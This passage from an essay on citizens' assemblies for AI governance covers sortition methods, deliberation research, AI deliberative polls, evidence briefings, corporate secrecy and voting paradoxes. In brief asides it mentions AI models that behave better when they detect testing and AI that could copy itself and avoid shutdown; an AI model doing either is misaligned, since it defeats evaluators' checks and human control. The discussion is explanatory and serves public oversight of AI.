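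Sortition leaves out people who refuse the invitation, and nearly everyone invited refuses. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates at 2 to 5 per cent. Sortition still has an advantage over an open invitation, because the organiser controls who is invited and can choose among the volunteers to make the group look more like the population.

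Some organisers mix the methods. Mehr Demokratie's *France draws lots again* describes a 2026 assembly in Lille in which 50 citizens chosen by lot sit with 11 members of parliament and 15 to 20 people from civil society organisations. The politicians may take the results more seriously if they helped write them, but they are used to winning arguments and could easily dominate the discussion.

### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

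Sortition for a mini-public normally involves two draws. The organiser first invites thousands of people at random, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. The organiser then draws the members from this pool within quotas, which set the minimum and maximum number from each group. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

The quality of the first draw depends on the list of people it is taken from. In Germany, municipalities keep the population registers, so organisers have to choose municipalities before they can choose people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares ways of choosing the municipalities, using data from the country's assembly on nutrition.

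In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. Switzerland has a national list, which made it easier to choose participants. The Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection from start to finish.

1. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 and over, balanced by age and sex. Each person got a letter with a link to a questionnaire about AI.
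2. Of these people, 734 answered, and 177 of them said they were willing and able to attend for four days. That is 2.5 per cent of the people invited.
3. The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and tried to balance the cantons, Switzerland's member states. They used population statistics and the responses they had received.
4. They gave each volunteer a chance of selection, adjusted so that the group would come as close as possible to all the targets at once, and drew names. These were looser than strict quotas, because a draw could miss a target slightly.
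5. When someone refused or couldn't come, they drew a replacement from the remaining volunteers in the same way, until they had 40 members.

| Stage | People | University graduates | Political right | Living in Vaud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| Volunteered | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% | 26.6% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% | 22.5% |

"Political right" here means people who placed themselves at 8 or above on a scale from 0 to 10. About 15 per cent of them volunteered, compared with 24 per cent of all respondents. Residents of Vaud volunteered more often, probably because the meetings were in their canton.

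The weighted draw worked well for education. An ordinary draw from the volunteers would have produced about 20 graduates, and the weighted one produced 15. It did less for people on the political right, who made up three of the 37 members who gave a political position. Their share of respondents would have given them four, so the shortfall was one person, though in a group this small it can look much larger as a percentage.

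The 734 respondents had also selected themselves, which is a bigger problem. Nine out of ten people never answered, and the EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off those who felt they knew little about it. If so, 44 per cent was probably too high a share of graduates to begin with. The organisers' report gives no population figures for education or politics, so readers can't check how closely the final group matched the population on either.

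Targets also can't correct for traits nobody measured. A non-graduate who gives up two weekends to discuss AI may be quite unlike most non-graduates. The members voted regularly and mostly had enough money. Jura, the smallest of the cantons, got eight of the 40 seats, while Neuchâtel, with more than twice as many people, got three. The organisers put this down to chance, refusals and replacements.

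Switzerland's national assembly on health costs had similar trouble. Most of its 2,004 volunteers were men, according to the University of Zurich, which helped run it. The second draw corrected that, but the university says education is particularly hard to balance.

One remedy is a quota on attitudes. Climate Assembly UK used a separate opinion poll to make sure its members were about as worried about climate change as the public was. An AI assembly could do the same if the poll's response rate were much higher than one in ten.

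### Four days and 20 proposals

The Swiss members met on two weekends in November 2025. On the first day they agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, and questioned two members of the national parliament, a centrist and a Green. On the second day they heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the third day they reduced these to five issues and set objectives for each. On the last day they wrote proposals, debated them together, and settled disagreements by voting.

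Members made 20 proposals, half for society at large and half for politicians. They wanted a federal office for AI, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. They also asked for more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people would keep meeting one another.

The members also proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and named EPFL as an example of an institution that should get it. EPFL's AI centre had organised the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied its main speaker. The members didn't feel manipulated, since they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and 57 per cent of the earlier respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. They also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. None of this proves bias,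 but the question would not have arisen if the organiser had no stake in the outcome.

No public authority had commissioned the proposals or promised to answer them, and none appears to have answered. The EPFL AI Center's news item about the report, *AI, good servant, bad master*, records only Salathé's hope of extending the assembly to all of Switzerland. The health assembly got slightly further, because a parliamentary committee heard its results and commended its members, as the University of Zurich notes.

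Even when authorities promise to respond to an assembly's proposals, a response isn't guaranteed. The Canton of Geneva told people invited to its assembly on democracy that the authorities would reply to their proposals in detail. It cancelled the assembly in February 2026, after the cantonal parliament objected to the lack of a specific mandate. About 1,000 people had already signed up, according to Swissinfo's *Assemblée citoyenne annulée*.

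### How much 40 people can represent

Even a perfect lottery can leave out a whole group. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, each draw has a 0.95 probability of missing it, so the chance that a 40-member assembly has no one from the group is 0.95 to the power 40, or about 13 per cent. With 100 members, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would be absent from about two-thirds of 40-member assemblies.

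A quota can guarantee such a group a seat if the organiser thinks of the group in advance and someone from it volunteers. But one member can't express all the disagreements within a group. Quotas also apply to one trait at a time, so an assembly can have the right number of young people and of non-graduates without including any young non-graduates.

A vote in a small assembly is also an imprecise measure of public opinion. If 22 of 40 randomly chosen people support a proposal, the usual margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so support in the population could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, list three further problems: biased population lists, low acceptance rates and group effects. Group effects arise because people who talk together for four days influence one another, so their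 votes contain less information than 40 separate answers would.

These are good reasons not to treat an assembly's vote as a forecast of a referendum. They matter less if the assembly's job is to find workable proposals and the reasons for and against them, because that depends more on having a variety of people than on matching the population exactly.

### Giving volunteers a fair chance

Quotas conflict with another aim of sortition, which is to give everyone the same chance of selection. Suppose that 100 people volunteer for a panel of ten, and 70 of them are graduates. An ordinary draw would give each volunteer a 10 per cent chance. If 40 per cent of the population are graduates, a panel that matches the population must have four graduates and six others. Each graduate's chance falls to 4 in 70, or about 6 per cent, and everyone else's rises to 6 in 30, or 20 per cent. No method of drawing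 can meet this quota and give everyone an equal chance.

With six or seven quotas, some of the inequality in volunteers' chances of being picked is avoidable. Older computer programs filled a panel one person at a time, choosing at random among people whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues tested one of these programs on data from ten real panels and found that it almost never picked volunteers who had several over-represented traits.

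Their own program, LEXIMIN, first builds a collection of complete panels that each meet every quota. It then assigns each panel a probability, so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has as high a chance as possible. Next it raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on, then draws one panel using the final probabilities. In one case, 312 people volunteered for 35 places, so equal chances would have been 11.2 per cent each. The old program gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen a chance of at most 0.32 per cent, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 6.7 per cent.

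Volunteers can also check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers used LEXIMIN to prepare 1,000 numbered panels and picked one live with lottery machines. Each volunteer could see beforehand how many of those panels included them.

LEXIMIN has weaknesses too. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that it uses only a few of the possible panels and often makes some volunteers almost certain to be selected. Volunteers can also improve their chances by lying, for example by claiming to have no degree if they expect few non-graduates to volunteer. In a large pool, lying can sometimes make selection almost certain.

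Their alternative gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. It is equivalent to drawing names at random, throwing the whole panel back if it breaks a quota, and repeating until one fits. Doing this literally would take far too long, but their faster program worked for 78 of 86 real lotteries. The panels contained more varied combinations of traits, and volunteers gained less by lying. But the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent under LEXIMIN. LEXIMIN is probably still the better choice for an organiser who mainly fears excluding people. Neither program helps include people who never volunteered.

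### When members drop out

A balanced panel can become unbalanced before it meets. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) examined 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. Many people withdraw just before the first day or don't turn up. By then it is too late to recruit anyone new, so organisers often keep alternates ready.

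Assos and colleagues wrote a program to choose the alternates. It estimates from past assemblies how likely each member is to drop out, simulates hundreds of possible sets of dropouts, and finds the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In simulations of three American assemblies, where the program was given the true probabilities, it needed only half as many alternates as members to do as well as an organiser who could pick from all the volunteers after seeing who had left. It did less well on the dropouts that really happened. In two of the three assemblies, a version that treated everybody as equally likely to leave did better, probably because the estimates were poor.

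The program also chooses alternates without a lottery. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, found that this approach often made some volunteers certain to be selected. Their method picks a panel that can withstand dropouts and keeps each person's chance of selection within limits the organiser sets. Narrower limits make the chances more equal, but they also move the panel further from its quotas.

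The selection of replacements needs as much supervision as the original draw. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had to remove seven replacement members because a recruiter for its polling company had found them through personal contacts.

### Pay, language and people without a vote

Many people can't afford to take part without help. Assos and colleagues say that organisers usually pay members and cover their travel, and they list childcare falling through and last-minute work among the likely reasons members drop out. Climate Assembly UK paid its members £150 a weekend. The Swiss report on AI doesn't say whether members received money or help with childcare. Organisers should offer both in the invitation letter, because people who need them may otherwise throw the letter away.

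Money won't persuade everyone to take part. Vincent Jacquet (2017) interviewed Belgians who had turned down invitations to mini-publics. Some had no time, but others disliked public meetings, felt incompetent or expected politicians to ignore the result. A clear mandate may help persuade the last group. Climate Assembly UK sent a fifth of its letters to poorer areas, where fewer people usually reply, to get enough volunteers from those areas.

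Language barriers exclude people less visibly. Residents who can't read the invitation won't answer it, so organisers need translations and interpreters if many people in the area speak another language at home. A national Swiss assembly would have to work in at least German, French and Italian, which costs more and slows discussion.

AI also affects many people who can't vote on it, and a lottery can include them if they are on the list it draws from. More than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreign nationals, but the 40 members were mainly Swiss. The organisers invited people from the age of 16, though the national voting age is 18. The members' age groups start at 18 and add up to 100 per cent, so apparently no 16- or 17-year-old took part. So few people of that age were in the pool that including them would have required a separate quota. People with no fixed address were not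 on the list, so an organiser would have to reach them through shelters or charities.

The most practical way to hear from people outside the polity, such as workers abroad who label data for AI companies, is usually to invite some of them as witnesses. Sampling the whole world is a far larger task, and using an AI model to imitate absent people produces only guesses about what they would say.

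## Informing the participants and running the discussion

People chosen by lot usually know about as much about AI as their neighbours do, and an organiser has perhaps four days to teach them more. But a group that hears slanted evidence, or whose members all take the same side, can finish with worse judgments than it started with.

### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting large groups. In his argument, people vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each person has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and the votes are independent, so one person being right doesn't make the next person any more or less likely to be right. If p is more than one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

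For 101 voters, that probability is the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), where p is each voter's chance of being right and C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick the k voters who are right. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if p is 0.6, but only about 2 per cent of the time if p is 0.4.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but voters who have all read the same mistaken article still tend to be wrong together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. Suppose 101 assembly members get their facts from a single briefing. Four times in five the briefing is sound, and each member is right with probability 0.6. One time in five it misleads them, and the probability drops to 0.4. The majority is then right about 79 per cent of the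 time. A thousand times as many members would raise this only to 80 per cent, because adding members does not correct a bad briefing that they all share.

Dietrich (2008) showed in *The premises of Condorcet's jury theorem are not simultaneously justified* that the difficulty is general. To treat votes as independent, you have to hold fixed everything the voters have in common, including any misleading evidence. But when that evidence misleads them, they are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann later replaced Condorcet's assumption with a weaker one, that evidence helps voters more often than it misleads them to the same degree. Under this assumption, larger groups still do better but never become infallible.

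When people share what they know in a discussion, each becomes better informed, but their votes also become more alike, so a mistake can spread to everyone. The theorem also requires a correct answer. Questions of value may not have one, and when they don't, the argument for asking citizens has to rest on their right to a say.

### Diversity and ability

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made a different argument for large, mixed groups. They simulated problem-solvers searching for the highest of 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random height. Every solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11, and moved ahead whenever one of those steps led to a higher point. When one solver got stuck, the next carried on from there. Ten solvers picked at random usually got higher than the ten who had done best alone, because the best ones used similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

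The political theorist Hélène Landemore relied on this result in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argued that because nobody knows in advance which experience a political problem will call for, it is safer to include many different people than to pick the ablest few. Organisers of assemblies have taken up the idea, and DemocracyNext's handbook for them, *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, states as a principle that many diverse people decide better than more homogeneous groups.

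The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem Hong and Page published alongside their simulation is close to trivial. It assumes that somebody available can improve on any answer short of the best. It then compares a varied group with what amounts to many copies of the single best solver, who will all get stuck in the same place. Thompson also thought that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness more than of diversity. Daniel Singer (2019) disputed this second point with further simulations, but Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) found that experts did better on less random landscapes, where what worked in one place also worked in another.

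Thompson's criticism of the theorem is persuasive, so nobody can cite Hong and Page as mathematical proof that citizens outperform experts. The problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model also recognise a better answer as soon as they reach it, whereas people arguing about AI often disagree about which answer is better. A varied group is still worth having, because a nurse and a lorry driver will each notice consequences that a room of engineers might miss.

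### What happens in real groups

In September 2019, 523 registered American voters from 47 states spent a long weekend in Dallas for America in One Room, the deliberative poll mentioned earlier. They discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes how experts from both parties vetted the briefings, moderators ran the small groups, and participants questioned panels of specialists who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 people stayed at home and answered the same surveys.

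*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) found that participants' views on policy became much less polarised and that their dislike of the other party fell sharply. Democrats and Republicans started very far apart on 26 of 49 proposals. According to Stanford News (2021), they moved closer on 22 of these, and the change was statistically significant on 19. According to a later account in the magazine Persuasion, views became less polarised on all 26, with the clearest change among people who began at the extremes. The later account may use a different measure.

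The effects on opinion probably faded. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, reports that participants moderated their views at first but later returned to their old ones, though they stayed more active in civic life. The Persuasion account is more optimistic because participants voted in 2020 in line with the policy views they held after deliberating. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a loyal Democrat whose views had moderated slightly would probably still have voted for the Democrat. Greater agreement also doesn't show that participants' views became more accurate.

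Deliberation had the opposite effect in Colorado. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment from the summer of 2005 in which 63 citizens met in ten small groups, each made up of either liberals from Boulder or conservatives from Colorado Springs. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. The cities ended up further apart, while disagreement within each group shrank. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme, so they were not just trying to impress their group.

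Psychologists call this group polarisation, and they usually give two causes. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments members hear support the side they already favour. People also compare themselves with the others and adjust their position to stay in good standing. Both could easily happen in a meeting about AI. Twelve people who already fear a data centre may leave more afraid, and a group of programmers who like chatbots may become more enthusiastic about them.

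The Dallas and Colorado experiments differed in so many ways that we can't tell which feature mattered by comparing them. In a Finnish experiment that helps answer this, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) divided about 200 people by their views on immigration and put some in like-minded groups and others in mixed ones. All the groups had a balanced briefing, a trained moderator and rules for respectful discussion.

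| | Colorado | Finland, like-minded groups | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views within each group | Similar | Similar | Mixed |
| Balanced briefing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moderator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on opinions | More extreme | No general polarisation | Less polarised |

The Finnish result suggests that good information and moderation can prevent much of the damage even when everyone in the group agrees. Mixing people with different views is still a sensible precaution, and it takes no extra work if the organiser has already surveyed participants. For discussions about AI, the organiser should mix people by how they feel about the technology as well as by political party.

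The effects of the briefing and the discussion are harder to separate. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a deliberative poll of more than 700 Californians, can separate them because one control group watched the video briefing without discussing it and another received nothing. If the video-only group changes its views as much as the participants do, an organiser could get the same effect much more cheaply by sending everyone a video.

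### Who does the talking

A group can include the right people and still hear from only some of them. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) put 470 people into 94 groups of five, varied the number of women in each, and had each group decide how to share out money, either by majority or unanimously. In most of the mixed groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared when women far outnumbered men and the group decided by majority. It also disappeared when there were few women but the decision had to be unanimous, probably because nobody could then ignore them.

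The experiment used small groups without moderators, so the gap may be smaller in a well-run assembly. An organiser should still measure speaking time, because moderators can easily miss a difference of this size. The members of the Swiss AI assembly made balanced speaking time one of their own rules. Most of the polls described below used Stanford's online platform, which, according to democracy.community, cuts speakers off after 45 seconds and prompts quiet members to contribute. This is fair, but 45 seconds is rather short for explaining why a safety test might be misleading.

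### Deliberative polls about AI

James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run most of the deliberative polls on AI, several of them with companies. One of these companies was Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to start such a poll to learn what people thought about its own products. Its first forum with the lab, in 2022, was about bullying in virtual worlds and involved more than 6,300 people in 32 countries.

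The second dealt with AI chatbots. Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals in online groups of about ten, with each country deliberating separately. Another 1,108 people served as controls. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results in unusual detail.

Opinions changed most clearly on privacy. Before the forum, 36 per cent of the American participants opposed letting a chatbot use a person's past conversations without telling them, and afterwards 52 per cent did. Opposition in Brazil rose from 43 to 57 per cent. Participants were much happier with the idea if users knew about it and could delete their history. In Spain, support for that version rose from 75 to 88 per cent. The views of people who had used chatbots and people who had not also became more similar.

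On most proposals, participants' opinions did not change measurably more than the control group's. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 proposals in each of the four countries, or 144 comparisons. Only 30 differences were statistically significant (11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States), and chance alone would produce about seven. Chang and colleagues fairly point out that it is also useful to know which opinions survive the counterarguments.

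Even those 30 should be read with some caution. Only 39 per cent of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74 per cent of the controls completed the second survey, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The largest German shift was on the proposal to use sources from the user's own country. Participants had started about 0.7 points below the controls on a 10-point scale, so some of that shift may be a return towards the average.

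Chang and colleagues go too far when they call the participants highly representative and apply the results to each country's whole population. The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants from online panels that people choose to join, and invited only those who said they were interested. It weighted the results by age, sex and education, but about 60 per cent of the Americans had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. That summer, Pew Research Center had found that only 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The two surveys' questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap.

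Meta chose the countries, and the agenda was about how chatbots should behave. Participants could say whether a chatbot should flirt with users, for example, but not whether a company should release a more powerful one. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50 to 54 per cent in the United States and from 66 to 75 per cent in Spain. This could reflect learning, but a company selling AI has an obvious interest in such a rise. *Understanding AI Adoption* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) describes a meeting the lab held in July 2026 on what drives people to adopt AI and what stands in the way. A body that organises public judgment on AI would look more neutral if it gave as much attention to good reasons for refusing it.

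The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's forum of November 2025 brought together Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. It asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to these uses if a person had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about users' cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. These views are reasonable, but hardly any company would object to them. A harder test would be to ask what participants would give up for these safeguards, such as speed or a lower price.

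A poll in October 2025 came closer to a public decision. It covered Colorado's original 2024 AI law, which regulated algorithms that help decide matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with controls for both. The Colorado sample's margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, too wide to guide a legislature on a close question. The state had already postponed the law from February to June 2026, according to Government Technology.

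### Preparing the evidence

Organisers can do most of the work on evidence before anyone meets:

1. List what participants need to know to answer the question, and separate what experts agree on from what they dispute and what nobody knows. Arguments about values should appear as arguments, with the best case for each side.

2. Write the briefing in plain language and try it on people who know nothing about the subject. Program for Public Consultation (2025), a survey group at the University of Maryland, explained AI in a few short sentences: early programs followed fixed instructions, while later ones learned from examples. An assembly on safety testing would need more than this, especially on what a test can fail to detect.

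3. Give the draft to people on every side, including some who hope the project fails. For the forum on AI agents, academics and groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing for balance. The organiser should also publish the objections it rejected.

4. Let each side choose some of its own speakers, and tell members who employs and funds them. Company engineers are often the only people who know how a system works, but in the survey before the Swiss assembly only 10 per cent of respondents trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly. Members should hear the experts question one another, and have time set aside for witnesses they ask for themselves.

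5. Ask a few factual questions before and after. If members finish with a false belief that the briefing should have corrected, the organiser needs to fix it before they vote.

The order of speakers also matters. At the European Commission's 2023 citizens' panel on virtual worlds, a virtual-reality artist spoke early on, appearing as her avatar, and described these worlds as free of ordinary discrimination. Members needed to hear a sceptic soon afterwards.

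Disagreement about catastrophic risk is the hardest thing to present fairly. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent on most versions of the question, but between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a chance of 10 per cent or more. More discussion may not resolve the disagreement. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks trying to understand one another. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

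These people couldn't settle their disagreement in two months, so an assembly won't settle it in a weekend. Averaging the estimates would give members a figure of about 10 per cent, which neither group believes. Putting one expert from each side on a stage can suggest that opinion is evenly divided when it may not be. It is better to show members the whole spread of estimates and then ask each expert what evidence would change her mind. Rosenberg and colleagues asked this question and found that independent proof that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown would bring the two groups slightly closer. Experts can also explain which policies they would accept if their opponents turned out to be right. A sceptic may support outside testing as an inexpensive precaution, and members can then recommend it without deciding who is right about extinction.

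The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence could supply a starting point for informing participants. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists members from countries including the United States, China, Russia and India, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. No single company or government could plausibly have picked such a group to suit itself. An organiser would still have to add local facts and the views of scientists who disagree with the panel.

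### What companies keep secret

A briefing can be fair and still lack the most important facts if companies keep them secret. Sometimes secrecy is justified, as with the unrepaired flaws that Mythos found. But companies also have commercial reasons to withhold test results, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

Disclosure laws partly help. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and to report on each new frontier model when they release it, though they may black out trade secrets. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and give it summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Members of an assembly could therefore read all the published documents without seeing the reports on unreleased models.

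Employees sometimes know what a report leaves out. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of AI companies signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. California law now protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. An organiser can invite former employees as witnesses, but should first ask the company in writing to release them from any agreement that would stop them answering. Their accounts may be mistaken or out of date, so the company should have a chance to reply.

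Independent evaluators can test claims that citizens can't check themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an American non-profit, have both examined models before release, but evaluators usually depend on the developer for access. METR disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 before publication. An assembly should ask evaluators what they requested but did not get, how long they had, and who could change their text.

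Even so, outsiders may not learn that an unreleased model exists, let alone how it behaved in tests or what staff already use it for. An audit covers only the dangers that someone thought to look for, and a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better during the test than in use.

Citizens can still make useful recommendations without these facts. The organiser can send the company written questions and publish its answers, including refusals. Judges in some American courts may tell a jury that it can assume missing evidence would have hurt the side that destroyed or withheld it. An assembly could adopt a milder version of that rule for when a company gives no good reason for its silence. Members can also make conditional recommendations about a kind of model without knowing whether it exists yet. For example, they might say that no company should release a model that can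 break into a well-defended network until an outside evaluator has confirmed that its safeguards work.

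## Turning many opinions into one decision

After the evidence and the discussion, an assembly still has to turn its members' opinions into one answer. Different rules for combining the same opinions can produce different answers.

### Three policies and no clear winner

Suppose 100 members must choose between pausing the development of the most powerful AI models, licensing them, and leaving companies free. The members fall into three blocs:

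| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Pause | License | Leave free |
| 33 | License | Leave free | Pause |
| 32 | Leave free | Pause | License |

The first bloc wants the strictest rule it can get. The second thinks a pause would hand the lead to other countries, so it prefers no rules to a pause. The third thinks licences would permanently protect the largest companies from competitors, while a pause would at least end.

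In head-to-head votes, pausing beats licensing by 67 to 33, licensing beats leaving companies free by 68 to 32, and leaving them free beats pausing by 65 to 35. Whichever option the assembly picks, about two-thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative. Condorcet also described this problem, now called a majority cycle.

The order of the votes then decides the outcome. If the chair puts pausing against licensing first, pausing wins that round and then loses to leaving companies free. If she starts with licensing against leaving companies free, the assembly ends up choosing pausing. If she starts with leaving companies free against pausing, it ends up choosing licensing. The policy that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the members' views can get whichever of the three she prefers.

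A ranked vote doesn't depend on the order. Members rank all three policies, the one with the fewest first choices drops out, and its supporters' votes move to their next choice. Here the policy of leaving companies free drops out, and pausing beats licensing by 67 to 33. But suppose one member moves from the second bloc to the third. Licensing now drops out instead, and leaving companies free beats pausing by 65 to 35. Her move changes the result from pausing to leaving companies free, even though no one, including her, has changed which of those two policies they prefer.

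The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. With more than two options, no method can meet all five of these conditions, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains in detail:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a group ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
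- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no single person whose preferences the group must always follow.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Head-to-head majority voting fails the second condition, and the ranked vote fails the last. The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that "the will of the people" was therefore incoherent. I think that goes too far, because Arrow's theorem shows that every method can fail, but not how often. It also applies only to rankings. Members who grade each policy separately, say from 0 to 10, give the assembly more information, though they can exaggerate their grades to help their favourite.

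### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

A different problem arises when an assembly votes on several linked questions. Suppose 99 members agree that there should be a pause if and only if an AI system is dangerous and a pause can be enforced.

| Members | Is it dangerous? | Can a pause be enforced? | Should there be a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 33 | No | Yes | No |
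| Majority | Yes (66) | Yes (66) | No (66) |

Each member is consistent, but the assembly as a whole accepts both reasons for a pause and rejects the pause. An organiser who wanted a pause could get one by asking only about danger and enforcement and letting the conclusion follow. An opponent could prevent one by asking only whether to pause, and either method would seem fair.

This is the discursive dilemma, and it extends beyond majority voting. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no rule treating all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for every combination of consistent individual views.

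A group can avoid this problem by voting only on the reasons and deducing the conclusion from them. But this can produce a decision that nobody supports. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think they can afford the loss, so a vote on the reasons approves the purchase. Yet each worker rejects one of the three points and therefore opposes it. People may also disagree about which questions are the reasons and which is the conclusion.

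Another way to avoid contradictions is to accept an answer only if more than two-thirds of members support it. With three questions, fewer than a third of members reject each accepted answer, so at least one member must agree with all of them, and the answers can't contradict each other. The drawback is that the assembly may not accept any answer. In the AI example, every majority is exactly two-thirds, so no answer would pass.

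Most assemblies should probably let the vote on the conclusion decide and publish the votes on the reasons beside it. The authority would then know that 33 of the opponents objected only because they thought nobody could enforce a pause. If inspectors later found a reliable way to enforce one, those members would have reason to change sides, and support would rise from 33 to 66.

### How discussion can help

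Discussion can prevent a majority cycle without producing agreement. Suppose the third bloc, which most wants companies left free, comes to see the choice as mainly one of how strict the rules should be. The policies then lie on a line from leaving companies free, through licensing, to a pause, so this bloc now ranks licensing second and a pause last. Licensing then beats a pause by 65 to 35 and still beats leaving companies free by 68 to 32, so it wins even though nobody has changed their first choice.

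Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked, because each person's support falls steadily on either side of a favourite point. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion produces them. They used nine deliberative polls in which people had ranked options on 13 issues before and after a weekend of discussion. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and measured the share it fitted.

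That share rose by about 10 percentage points on average. The biggest change was in New Haven, Connecticut, where it rose from 52 to 80 per cent when people discussed whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. Half of the New Haven participants discussed taxes first and half discussed the local airport first. In both halves, most of the rise on taxes came during the tax discussion, which suggests that the discussion caused it. Participants didn't generally come closer to agreeing on a favourite option, and on nine of the 13 issues they moved further apart.

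The gain averaged 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but the three prominent issues, which included Australia's referendum on becoming a republic, showed no average gain. On those three, the share rose among participants who finished with more knowledge and fell among the rest.

National AI policy was a low priority for American voters in 2026, so discussion may help with it. It may help less in a town already fighting over a data centre. The evidence is also narrow, since nine of the 13 issues were about electricity in Texas. And cycles may be fairly rare even without discussion. Before discussion, one option beat or tied with every other head to head on all 13 issues, although discussion changed which option that was on eight of them.

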